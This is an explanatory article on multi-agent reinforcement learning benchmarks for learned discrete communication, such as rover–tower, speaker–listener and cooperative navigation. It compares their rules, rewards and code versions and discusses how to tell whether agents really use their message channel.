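# Test environments for coordination among learning agents with limited discrete messages

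## Agents with partial views and small vocabularies

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act well in a shared environment. Researchers use small simulated tasks to test whether such programs can also learn to communicate. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) introduced one such task, rover–tower, in which a rover has to drive to a destination it cannot see. A tower can see both the rover and the destination, but at each step it may send the rover only one of five symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The rover's arrival is good evidence that the pair has worked out a code. Success in similar-looking tasks does not always show this, because a team may do well even if its messages have no effect.

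### Learning by trial and error

An agent is a program that chooses actions from what it observes. The rover and the tower are both agents. The rule that turns an agent's observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. Time runs in discrete steps, and after each step the environment produces a number, the reward. In rover–tower the reward falls as the rover's distance from its destination grows. One run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many papers multiply a reward that comes $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more.

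The network's weights are arbitrary at first, so the agent acts more or less at random. REINFORCE, one of the oldest learning methods, runs an episode, records the return $G$ that followed each action $a$, and moves the policy's weights $\psi$ a small step in the direction $G\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid h)$, where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy gave to $a$ after the history $h$. This makes actions followed by high returns more probable. Returns from single episodes are noisy, so many methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates how good an action is, and use its estimate in place of the raw return. Only the learning algorithm receives the reward, so a trained rover cannot find the destination by checking whether its score is improving.

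This procedure does not reward communication itself. The update strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high return, whether or not the agents used informative symbols to achieve it.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

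- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions, where one action from every agent together makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$;
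- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives the whole team a single number;
- for each agent, a finite set of observations;
- an observation function, the probability that the agents receive a given set of observations after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$;
- a horizon (the number of steps in an episode) or a discount factor.

The observation function makes an agent's view partial when it leaves out facts that affect the agent's best action, as the rover's observation leaves out the destination. A policy therefore normally depends on the agent's whole history $h_i$ of observations and actions, and $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ given that history. Some researchers use policies that depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well where the past is not useful.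 Memory can thus help an agent compensate for a partial view without relying on a partner.

The aim is to find the joint policy, one policy per agent, with the highest expected return. This is hard even for tiny problems. Suppose a rover observes only the latest symbol it was sent, one of five, and acts three times, each time moving up, down, left or right or staying put. It can face 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 different histories. A deterministic policy assigns a move to each, so the rover alone has $5^{31}$ policies, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The number of candidate policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, and finding the best joint policy of a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. The problem would be far easier if every agent observed the full state, because one could solve it as a single decision-maker's problem and give each agent its part of the solution. Because Dec-POMDPs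 are so hard to solve, learning methods for them search for good joint policies with no guarantee of finding the best. Agents that ignore a channel may therefore have failed to find a use for it.

Some tasks in this literature don't fit the Dec-POMDP definition exactly, because it requires all agents to share one reward. Iqbal and Sha use a more general model, the partially observable Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward function. In rover–tower, each pair's reward depends on its own rover, so each pair acts as a separate team of two alongside the other pairs.

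### Adding messages

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this setting by having each agent choose both an ordinary action and a symbol $m$ from a finite set $M$ at every step. The action affects the world. Other agents observe the symbol, but it has no direct effect on the world or the reward. The symbol the tower sends at step $t-1$ becomes part of the rover's input at step $t$. A symbol can therefore raise the return only by changing what a receiver does.

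Planning researchers had made the same distinction. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) model messages as changing the receivers' beliefs but not the state of the world, though they concede that this separation is sometimes blurry in practice. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) define the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages and a cost for sending each one, with a free null message for an agent that has nothing to send. In both models a message arrives within the same step, before the receiver next acts, whereas in the setting of Foerster and colleagues it arrives one step late, so the rover must make its first move without a message.

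As Amato points out, the extension is a convenience, since one can always put the messages into the ordinary action and observation sets and subtract their costs from the reward, which gives a plain Dec-POMDP. The small vocabulary makes the problem interesting. If messages were free, instant, noiseless and of any length, every agent could do no better than send its full observation at every step, and the team would act as one agent with all the views combined. Pynadath and Tambe show that free communication moves the problem of constructing an optimal team from NEXP-complete down to PSPACE-complete, a class thought to be easier. Five symbols are too few to send a full observation, so the tower has to encode two positions on a map as one of them, and the rover has to respond to that symbol as the encoding requires.

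Recent work uses the same basic setup. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$, where $\tau_i$ is the agent's own history and $m_{-i}$ is the messages from all other agents. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each message is one of $K$ symbols, and an agent receives messages only from partners within a fixed radius and its network takes a weighted average of them. That averaging is part of the agents' design, whereas in rover–tower the channel is part of the task. The symbols are among the tower's actions and the rover's observations, so every learning method compared on the task uses the same channel.

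Foerster and colleagues explain that a code is hard to find by trial and error because each agent's learning depends on a skill the other doesn't yet have. Suppose the tower sends a helpful symbol by chance. The return improves only if the rover happens to respond correctly. If the rover does something else, the update makes the tower less likely to send that symbol again. Meanwhile, a rover that receives random symbols gains nothing by responding to them.

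### Partners that are learning too

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. Each learner would face an ordinary single-agent problem if the others' policies were fixed, but the others are learning too. Suppose that for the first thousand episodes the tower mostly sends symbol 3 when the destination is to the left, and the rover learns to drive left on symbol 3. If the tower's policy then drifts so that symbol 3 mostly goes with destinations to the right, the same move after the same observation earns a lower return. The rules of the simulation are the same, but the rover's environment has changed because it includes the tower's policy. This is called non-stationarity.

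Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a stationary environment, so their guarantees do not hold when several agents learn at once. Amato notes that independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately estimates the value of its own actions, may never converge, though it often performs well. Foerster and colleagues had to switch off experience replay, the reuse of stored episodes, because old episodes record the behaviour of partners that have since changed. Communication may partly solve this problem. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) argue in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* that agents can stabilise learning by sharing their observations, intentions or experience.

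The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information from all the agents. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own history, including any symbols it has received. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea. He takes it to cover anything the learning algorithm uses that the agents will lack when they act, such as other agents' policies, shared network weights or a joint estimate of value. Team decision theorists in the 1950s and 1960s already thought of solving a problem for the whole team and then assigning each member its part.

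The most common technique for policy-gradient methods is a centralised critic, which takes every agent's observation and action as input. Iqbal and Sha explain that this helps because, once the partners' actions are among the inputs, the same inputs lead to the same next state even if the partners' policies have changed. The longer-run value still depends on those policies, so the critic has to be updated as they change. The critic is used only during training. A rover's critic can take the destination into account, but it cannot pass the destination to the rover during execution, so it cannot replace the tower.

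Amato reports that centralised critics are, in theory and under mild assumptions, no better than separate ones, and that in practice the two often perform similarly. He also warns against critics that take the true state as their only input. In a standard test problem, two agents must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and they may first listen for a noisy clue. A critic that uses only the true state gives the same value to a team that has listened ten times as to one that has not listened, so the agents get no credit for listening. The same seems to apply to messages. If a symbol's only effect is to inform the receiver, the sender gets no credit when sending it unless the critic's input includes the symbol.

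### Watching, convention and message

A team that coordinates well need not be exchanging messages. Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate the alternatives with two robots that have to meet.

The robots may coordinate by observing each other. Suppose they have agreed to meet at one site if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another site otherwise. Robot 1 can then learn where to meet from robot 2's position, without receiving a message. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. It can be subtle, as when some sites hold only one robot at a time and a robot on such a site can infer that the other is elsewhere without seeing it.

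The robots may coordinate by convention, an arbitrary but shared habit. They could agree beforehand to meet at the first site when it is sunny and at the second when it is not. Both observe the weather, neither can affect it, and no information passes between them. Often a convention needs no cue. If the only meeting place is the lander that brought them, and neither robot's movements affect the other's, each can plan its own shortest route and the pair will do as well as possible.

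A robot may also communicate directly, by sending a symbol through a dedicated channel. When a team with such a channel scores well, researchers usually hope direct communication is the reason.

The distinction is easy to blur because messages also rest on convention. If the tower's five symbols stand for the rover's five moves, there are 5! = 120 ways to match them, all equally good as long as both agents use the same one. Amato describes the general difficulty that when several joint policies are equally good, each agent alone may be indifferent between its actions, while a mixture of two good policies is bad. Agents that train together settle on shared conventions, which stay in their weights. A team can therefore start an episode with a great deal of prior agreement, and an observer who sees only smooth teamwork may credit the channel for coordination that came from training.

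The cases differ in what happens if the channel fails, for instance if every symbol becomes the same symbol. Robots that watch each other, or that always go to the lander, lose nothing. A rover whose destination varies from episode to episode loses its only source of information about where to go, because it cannot see the destination and no agreement made in advance can supply it. Foerster and colleagues hold that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that partial views often call for messages, but allows that trained agents can do without them in some environments.

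Whether a task requires messages does not determine whether a team uses them. Agents may fail to learn a code that the task requires, or they may come to depend on one when they could have solved the task without it.

### Kinds of evidence

The strongest evidence that agents rely on their channel comes from the rules of the task. If researchers can calculate the best return that any team could reach without messages, a team that reliably scores higher must be using its channel. Otherwise, they compare agents trained with a channel to the same agents trained without one, called a no-message baseline. They also vary the channel's size, its reliability or the penalty for sending messages, and see whether the return changes accordingly. Other experiments alter the symbols or swap the partner after training to test for positive signalling (an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does)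 and positive listening (an agent's behaviour changes with the messages it receives). Audits apply such tests to agents and benchmarks that others have published, and some studies try the same ideas in messier settings, such as simulations of computer networks and robots.

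## How the navigation and speaker–listener tasks are built

The navigation and speaker–listener tasks both run on a small simulated plane where disc-shaped agents propel themselves. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) introduced this particle world to test whether agents would develop a language if they needed one. Each agent had a private goal, such as reaching a landmark or getting another agent to reach one. At every step it could send all the others one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 20, for a small penalty in reward. The agents developed a simple code. When they had no symbols, they pointed at things or guided their partners, and when those signals were unavailable too, they could still push a partner into place. Agents with bodies can therefore coordinate without messages, and the later tasks differ in how many of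 these physical alternatives they allow.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, reused the world to compare learning algorithms. They dropped Mordatch and Abbeel's assumption that all agents have the same abilities and policy, so one agent could be a speaker and another a listener. They defined several tasks, only some of which have a message channel, and released the code as OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*.

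### The particle world

Space is continuous, and the plane has no walls. At each step a mobile agent chooses one of five moves: push left, right, up or down, or do nothing. A push changes the agent's velocity, and the velocity then changes its position. In OpenAI's code, an agent with velocity $v$ and position $p$ that applies a force $F$ ends the step with

$$v' = 0.75\,v + 0.1\,F, \qquad p' = p + 0.1\,v',$$

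where each push has a force of 5. Friction removes a quarter of the velocity at every step, so an agent keeps drifting after it stops pushing. A single push from rest moves the agent 0.05 units in that step and 0.2 units in the end. An agent that keeps pushing one way from rest needs eight steps to cover one unit, and then drifts about half a unit further unless it brakes.

Agents and landmarks start at random points between −1 and 1 on each axis. They are typically 1 to 2 units apart, according to the Farama Foundation's *MPE* page, so reaching a landmark can take a good part of an episode. Episodes last 25 steps by default. The same page attributes this length to OpenAI's code, but that code never ends an episode by itself and registers the speaker–listener task with a limit of 100 steps. The default does match the snapshots that Lowe and colleagues published, which run from step 0 to step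 25.

An agent that can speak also chooses one symbol per step. The code represents the symbol as a row of numbers, one per vocabulary symbol, with a 1 for the chosen symbol and 0 for the rest. It copies this row into the observations the other agents receive after the step. A symbol therefore arrives one step late, as in the setting of Foerster and colleagues, and an agent's first observation has only zeros where the message would be.

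OpenAI has archived its code. The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source reinforcement learning software, took over the tasks, first including them in its PettingZoo library and later moving them to a separate package, MPE2. Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)* directs users to the new package, which keeps the old task names and version numbers. Version 1.1.1 of Farama Foundation's *MPE2* came out in September 2026. In MPE2, cooperative navigation is `simple_spread_v3`, the speaker–listener task is `simple_speaker_listener_v4`, and the reference task, in which both agents move and speak, is `simple_reference_v3`.

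### Observations, symbols and rewards

The table below describes the three tasks. The observations and the number of symbols come from the source code and are the same in both versions. The OpenAI rewards follow OpenAI's code, which adds up the agents' individual rewards and gives every agent the total. The Farama rewards follow the PettingZoo source code for Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, *Simple Speaker Listener* and *Simple Reference*, and the weighting described in the documentation.

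The formulas use these symbols:

- $D$ is the sum, over all landmarks, of the distance from the landmark to the nearest agent.
- $c_i$ is the number of other agents that agent $i$ is touching, and $C$ is the sum of $c_i$ over all agents, so each touching pair adds 2.
- $d$ is the listener's distance from its target. In the reference task, $d_{\text{own}}$ and $d_{\text{partner}}$ are the two agents' distances from their own targets.
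- $\rho$ is an adjustable weight, called `local_ratio` in the software, with a default of 0.5.

| Agent | Observes | Can send | Reward per step, OpenAI | Reward per step, Farama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 agents in cooperative navigation | Own velocity and position; relative positions of all landmarks and both other agents; four message slots that always hold zero (18 numbers) | Nothing | $-3D - 3 - C$ | $-\rho\,c_i - (1-\rho)\,D$ |
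| Speaker | Colour of the target landmark (3 numbers) | 1 of 3 symbols | $-2d^2$ | $-d^2$ |
| Listener | Own velocity; relative positions of 3 landmarks; the speaker's last symbol (11 numbers) | Nothing | $-2d^2$ | $-d^2$ |
| Each of 2 agents in the reference task | Own velocity; relative positions of 3 landmarks; colour of the partner's target; the partner's last symbol (21 numbers) | 1 of 10 symbols | $-(d_{\text{own}}^2 + d_{\text{partner}}^2)$ | $-\rho\,d_{\text{partner}} - (1-\rho)\,\frac{d_{\text{own}} + d_{\text{partner}}}{2}$ |

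### Cooperative navigation

Three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Any agent may cover any landmark. The agents are large, with a radius of 0.15, so two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart.

The navigation task has no message channel. OpenAI's task list marks it "N" for communication, and the code sets every agent to silent. The documentation can cause confusion because it lists "communication" as part of the observation. Each agent does have four inputs reserved for its partners' messages, but they are always zero. A high score in the unmodified task therefore can't be evidence that agents used messages.

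Adding a channel would not raise the best possible score either. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks and lacks only its partners' velocities. All velocities start at zero, so each agent's first observation determines the complete state of the world. The physics is also deterministic by default, so each agent could work out the best plan for the whole team and carry out its own part. The agents would need only a convention for choosing between equally good plans.

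Real agents do not plan perfectly, so a channel could still help them, for instance by letting each agent say which landmark it is heading for. But Kilinc and Montana (2018), in *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations*, found that agents trained independently did about as well as agents trained centrally, and concluded that the original task has "no real need for inter-agent communication".

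### The speaker–listener task

In the speaker–listener task, which Lowe and colleagues called Cooperative Communication, the speaker observes which landmark is the target but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't observe which one it is. Neither agent can gesture, because the speaker is immobile and doesn't observe the listener's movements. The listener also doesn't observe the speaker's position.

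The source code sets the size of the speaker's channel to 3, so the speaker has three symbols. The documentation gives an action space of size three but lists ten symbols, from `say_0` to `say_9`. That list probably came from the reference task, which does have ten, and it is still in the MPE2 edition of Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener*. Each message is encoded as three inputs, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0. This allows three possible messages, just enough to name the three landmarks, rather than the eight that a three-bit message would allow.

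The published description also differs from the code on what the agents observe. Lowe and colleagues wrote that the listener observes the landmarks' colours. In the code it observes only their relative positions, always in the order red, green, blue, so it can learn that a symbol means "the first landmark on the list". Lowe and colleagues also wrote that the speaker learns to name the colour "based on the motions of the listener". In the code the speaker observes only the target's colour, which stays the same for the whole episode. It can therefore name the destination but can't correct the listener's course, as the tower in rover–tower can by observing its rover.

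In an example episode, the listener starts at (0, 0), and the landmarks are red at (0.8, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.6) and blue at (0.2, −0.9). Red is the target, and the speaker and listener have learned to use the third symbol for red.

1. **Before the first move.** The speaker observes the numbers (0.65, 0.15, 0.15), which stand for red. The listener observes a velocity of zero, the three landmark positions and a message of (0, 0, 0). Nothing in its observation distinguishes the target from the other two landmarks.
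2. **Step 1.** The speaker sends the third symbol. The listener has to choose its move at the same time, so it waits. It ends the step 0.8 units from the target, and the reward is $-0.8^2 = -0.64$.
3. **Step 2.** The listener's observation now contains (0, 0, 1), and it pushes right. This moves it only 0.05 units, for a reward of −0.56. The speaker's observation hasn't changed, and it sends the same symbol again.
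4. **Steps 3 to 5.** The listener pushes right three more times. It is now 0.41 units from the target, and its velocity is 1.37. Drifting will carry it 0.3 times its velocity, which is also 0.41.
5. **Steps 6 to 25.** The listener stops pushing and drifts onto the landmark, covering a quarter of the remaining distance in each step.

The rewards add up to about −2.3, compared with −16 if the listener had stayed where it was. OpenAI's version doubles both figures because it adds the two agents' identical rewards. The listener can time its drift without memory because its observation includes its velocity, but it needs memory if the speaker sends the symbol only once. Lowe and colleagues used agents without memory, so their speaker had to keep sending the symbol.

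The message in this task only has to identify which of the three landmarks is the target. The environment picks the target at random in each episode, so the listener, like the rover in rover–tower, depends on a message to know where to go.

### The reference task

In the reference task, both agents move and both speak. Each has its own target among three landmarks and sees the colour of its partner's target but not its own. Each agent must therefore tell its partner the colour of the partner's target, as the speaker does in the speaker–listener task. An agent chooses one of ten symbols together with one of five moves, giving 10 × 5 = 50 possible actions. The text of the MPE2 edition of Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* gives this figure, though the summary table on the same page lists five.

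Both agents move, but neither observes the other's position, and they pass through each other without colliding. An agent therefore can't guide its partner by moving, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents could, and can communicate only through messages.

The Farama version has an odd reward. Its documentation describes the "local" part as depending on an agent's distance from its own target. The code instead uses the partner's distance from the partner's target. With the default weight of 0.5, an agent's reward works out to

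$$-0.25\,d_{\text{own}} - 0.75\,d_{\text{partner}}.$$

An agent can thus gain three times as much from directing its partner well as from reaching its own target. This favours good speaking over good listening, the opposite of what researchers would expect from the documentation alone. In OpenAI's version, both agents receive the same total reward, which is computed from squared distances, so an agent far from its target lowers the reward much more than one close to it.

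### Navigation tasks in which messages matter

Cooperative navigation becomes a test of communication only when researchers hide something. Kilinc and Montana built six versions with three agents, in two groups.

In one group of tasks, only one "gifted" agent observes the true positions of the landmarks, while the others observe false ones. The gifted agent may stay the same throughout training, change from episode to episode, or be whichever agent is currently nearest the centre. It must send the true positions in its message because the other agents can see it move, but its movement reveals only the landmark it is heading for, and the team has to cover all three.

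In the other group, each landmark belongs to a particular agent, and an agent scores well only by occupying its own. Each agent observes one landmark correctly, which may be a partner's. The sender must then tell the right partner the true position of that partner's landmark. Here too, the pattern of who correctly observes which landmark may be fixed, change between episodes or change within one. If it is fixed, the agents can learn during training who needs to hear from whom, so the message only needs to give the position.

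In these tasks, each agent outputs a number between 0 and 1, or one number per partner, that sets its priority for sharing its observation. A rule outside the agents then copies the full observation of the agent with the highest number to the receivers. The agents learn when to share and with whom, but they send no symbols, so the tasks don't test whether they can invent a code. If they could send only a few symbols, they would also have to compress the positions, which is a harder problem.

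Another way to hide information is to limit what each agent observes. The MPE2 edition of Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* has one setting that limits each agent to its nearest few partners and another that limits it to its nearest few landmarks. The agent then doesn't know the positions of any partners or landmarks out of view. If two agents each observe only their nearest landmark, and it is the same one, the third agent could tell one of them in a message that another landmark is free.

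This variant has two problems as a test. Every agent is still silent, so the researcher also has to add a channel. And according to the Farama Foundation, agents can generally solve the task with limited sight, because they can learn to cover whatever is near them without global information. It gives no figures, but if it is right, a team with a channel might do well while hardly using the channel.

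Researchers can also change the timing by requiring the agents to occupy the landmarks all at once or one after another. *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Memory-Driven Communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2019) studies six tasks that require coordination and synchronisation, with teams of up to six agents. The agents read and write a shared memory that holds a vector of real numbers, so this channel isn't discrete either.

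In a timing task, the information a message must carry depends on the rest of the design. If the agents can see each other, each can observe when its partners arrive, and a message could add only what a partner intends to do next. If they can't, they must use messages to report their arrivals. Agents don't need messages to follow a required order of landmarks if the order is the same in every episode, but they do if the environment draws it at random and only one agent observes it.

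| Change to cooperative navigation | What the message must carry | What can make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| One gifted agent observes the true landmarks | The landmarks' true positions | Nothing in the rules, though a fixed gifted agent makes it easier to learn whom to believe |
| A partner observes the agent's own landmark | The true position of the receiver's landmark | Nothing in the rules, though a fixed pattern settles who must tell whom |
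| Each agent observes only its nearest partners or landmarks | Which distant landmarks exist or are still free | Covering whatever is near |
| Agents must occupy landmarks at the same moment | When a partner will arrive | A clear view of the partners |
| Agents must occupy landmarks in order | The order, or that the previous landmark has been taken | An order that never changes, and a clear view of the partners |

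### One name, several tasks

Two papers' results on "Simple Spread" or "cooperative navigation" may come from different versions of the task, even when nobody changed it on purpose. The most common difference is in the reward. OpenAI's code checks each agent for collisions with every agent in the world, including itself, and an agent is always at distance zero from itself. Every agent therefore loses one point per step whatever it does. Because the code sums the three agents' rewards, each agent's reward includes a constant −3 per step, or −75 over 25 steps. The Farama version leaves out these self-collisions, while OpenRL's copy, *simple spread*, keeps them.

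The MindSpore library runs the Farama version with `local_ratio` set to 0. By the documented weighting, this removes the collision penalty, so its agents have little reason to learn to avoid each other, which is half of the task. When $D$ is 0.6 and two of the three agents are touching, each agent receives −6.8 under OpenAI's rules. Under the Farama defaults, the two touching agents receive −0.8 and the third receives −0.3. With MindSpore's setting, all three receive −0.6.

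MPE2 adds an option that drops the collision penalty for the first stage of training, and another that ends the episode as soon as every landmark has an agent within 0.1 units. Because every step's reward is zero or negative, ending early never lowers the return.

The most important difference for studying communication is whether the messages are really discrete. OpenAI's code copies whatever numbers the learning algorithm outputs into the partner's observation, without checking that exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. Many algorithms use the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces a discrete choice with a smooth approximation so that it can be trained by gradient steps. During training, an agent may therefore send something like (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Mordatch and Abbeel used this method but switched to true symbols for testing. Without that switch, the message remains three real numbers,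 which can carry far more information than the name of a landmark. MPE2 makes the agent choose a single symbol by default, but its `continuous_actions` setting lets agents send any three numbers between 0 and 1.

To interpret a score on one of these tasks, a reader needs to know the package and version, the value of `local_ratio`, the episode length, any limits on what agents observe, and whether the agents sent single symbols during testing.

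## How the treasure collection and rover–tower tasks are built

Treasure collection and rover–tower run in the same particle world as the navigation and speaker–listener tasks. Iqbal and Sha built them to test a new kind of critic that uses attention. To estimate the value of one agent's action, the critic gives each of the other agents a weight and mixes their observations and actions in proportion to those weights. Earlier centralised critics often took every agent's observation and action as one long input. Iqbal and Sha compare their critic to a soccer defender, who watches the nearest attackers and the player with the ball but can usually ignore the other team's goalkeeper.

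Treasure collection lets researchers add agents without making the task much harder, so it tests how well a learning method copes with larger teams. In rover–tower, each agent's reward depends on a single partner, and the partner changes, so the critic has to learn which other agent matters. Iqbal and Sha did not design either task to study language, and only rover–tower has a message channel.

### Treasure collection

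Six of the eight agents are hunters and two are banks. There are six treasures on the plane, each in one of two colours, and each bank accepts one colour. A hunter may pick up a treasure of either colour and must then bring it to the bank of the matching colour. Once picked up, a treasure reappears at a random place. The banks aim to gather as much treasure as possible from the hunters.

Iqbal and Sha describe three kinds of reward but give no amounts:

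| Event | Hunters | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Any hunter collects a treasure | Every hunter gains | Nothing |
| Any hunter deposits a treasure | Every hunter gains | Every bank gains |
| Hunters collide | They lose | Nothing |

Because the hunters share gains, an idle hunter gets as much reward from a teammate's catch as the teammate does. If hunter 4 drifts in a corner while hunter 2 collects three treasures, a learning method that uses only the return will make hunter 4 more likely to drift in a corner again. Separating each hunter's contribution takes many episodes or a good critic. This is the credit assignment problem, which Iqbal and Sha named as the task's challenge in the slides for their presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

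The agents send no messages, but each sees the positions of all the others, as the scenario's name in the released code, `fullobs_collect_treasure`, also suggests. The hunters still have to divide the work, because two that chase the same treasure waste a trip and may collide. They can do this by watching one another or by following habits from training, such as always taking the nearest treasure. A high score is therefore evidence that the agents work well together without sending messages.

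### Rover–tower

Rover–tower has four rovers and four towers. At the start of each episode, the environment randomly pairs them in one of 24 possible ways, so any given rover and tower work together in about a quarter of episodes. At every step, both members of a pair receive the negative of the rover's distance from its destination as their reward. Iqbal and Sha describe the setting as an alien planet with poor visibility and little infrastructure.

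The rover–tower task resembles four speaker–listener tasks side by side, and it is named `multi_speaker_listener` in the released code. It is harder because the rovers are blind. In speaker–listener, the listener sees all three landmarks, so the speaker can name the target and let the listener steer itself. A rover can't see the landmarks, so the tower has to steer it.

Iqbal and Sha do not state whether a rover observes its own position or velocity (the listener observes its velocity), or how a tower recognises its rover. They write that towers can locate "the rovers as well as their destinations", but a tower can't identify its partner among four rovers from positions alone when the pairing changes every episode. The environment must therefore either show each tower only its own rover and destination, or mark which rover belongs to it. It also has to deliver each tower's symbol to the right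 rover, whereas in most particle-world tasks with a channel, a message goes to every agent that can hear it.

A rover that can tell which tower it has been given could learn a separate code for each of the four towers. Otherwise, all four towers must use the same code, or the same symbol would mean "left" in one episode and "up" in the next. In either case, a private code between one rover and one tower isn't enough. Random pairing doesn't test agents with unfamiliar partners, though, because the eight agents train together and every rover has worked with every tower many times by the end.

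Sources also differ on episode length. In the paper's appendix, Iqbal and Sha write that they reset each environment after 100 steps. Their instructions for reproducing the experiments, in *Code for Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, specify 100 steps for treasure collection and 25 for rover–tower. For rover–tower, 25 is more likely to be right because it is specific to the task and comes from those instructions.

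### One episode of rover–tower

Suppose the environment has paired rover 1 with tower 3, and the rover's destination is 0.8 units to its right and 0.6 units up. The agents have learned to use symbol 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left, 4 for right and 5 for staying put. If the rover moves by the same physics as the listener in the speaker–listener task, each push eventually moves it 0.2 units, so it needs four pushes to the right and three upwards. As in the other particle tasks, a symbol arrives one step late.

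| Step | Tower sends | Rover last received | Rover's move | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (right) | Nothing | Stays put | 1.00 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 (right) | 4 (right) | Pushes right | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 (up) | 4 (right) | Pushes right | 0.73 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 (up) | 1 (up) | Pushes up | 0.52 |
| 8 | 5 (stay) | 1 (up) | Pushes up | 0.39 |
| 9 to 25 | 5 (stay) | 5 (stay) | Drifts | Less than 0.01 |

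The tower stops sending "right" when the rover has covered only about 0.25 of the 0.8 units, because one more push is already on its way and drift will cover the remaining distance. The tower has to time the drift because the rover has no information about how far it has to go, whereas the listener in the speaker–listener task times its own. If the tower's observation leaves out the rover's velocity, steering will be rougher than in this example, because a drifting rover and a stationary one at the same spot look the same. Iqbal and Sha's policies depend only on the latest observation, so the tower can't work out the velocity by comparing two steps. The rover can't store an instruction either, so the tower must keep sending symbols to keep it moving.

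Each member of the pair ends the episode with a return of about −7.1, while a rover that never moved would have ended with −25. In an episode of 100 steps, the guided rover would still have about −7.1, because it spends the extra time at its destination, but the idle rover would have −100. The guided rover's lead therefore grows from about 18 points to about 93, so it is worth checking which episode length a paper used before comparing its scores with others.

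Four rover–tower pairs work at the same time, and one pair's success does not affect another's reward. Iqbal and Sha could therefore compare average rewards directly between versions of the task with different numbers of agents. In treasure collection, adding hunters changes how much treasure the team can gather, so they had to divide by the range of rewards that agents reached in each version.

### A channel in the task or in the network

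Iqbal and Sha contrast rover–tower, where the channel is part of the task, with methods that let agents' policies exchange continuous information freely.

Several well-known methods put the channel inside the agents' neural networks. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) summarises three of them. In CommNet, each agent makes its decisions using its own observation and the average of the other agents' messages. ATOC adds a gate that controls when an agent communicates with its neighbours. TarMAC uses attention so that receivers can learn which messages matter to them. The messages in such methods are vectors of real numbers that one part of a network computes and another part takes as input.

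The two designs differ in how a sender learns. When the message is a layer in a network, training can trace the receiver's error back through the message to the sender's weights and find which small change in the message would have helped. A tower's symbol is an action like any other, so the tower has to learn from rewards, usually with the help of a critic, whether sending symbol 4 helped. The distinction is less clear for some algorithms. Iqbal and Sha ran the algorithm by Lowe and colleagues with the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, so training could adjust its symbols by gradient steps.

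Making the communication channel part of the task simplifies some experiments. The channel then works even with a learning method that trains each agent separately and has no built-in way to communicate. Researchers can also remove it by changing the task, without changing the learning method. When the channel is part of the network, removing it changes the agents, so a drop in score might come partly from the smaller or different network.

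The difference can also make a test misleading, because a method with its own internal channel gives the agents a second way to communicate in rover–tower. A vector of real numbers could give the rover the exact direction and distance of its destination, so the pair would not need a five-symbol code. Dolan and colleagues tried such a method on an asynchronous version of rover–tower. It feeds each agent's policy a vector computed from the features of nearby agents. A good score under this kind of method would show that some channel matters, but not that the agents had learned to use the five symbols.

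Attention in the critic is also easy to mistake for communication. Iqbal and Sha plotted the attention weights for one rover and found that it attended strongly to its paired tower, whichever tower that was, although it wasn't explicitly trained to. The weights belong to the rover's critic, which is used only during training. They show that the critic learned which tower's observations and actions best predict the rover's return, but not that the rover changes its moves in response to the tower's symbols, which would be positive listening.

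### The two tasks compared

| | Treasure collection | Rover–tower |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Little: every agent sees all the others' positions | Nearly everything, for the rover, including its destination |
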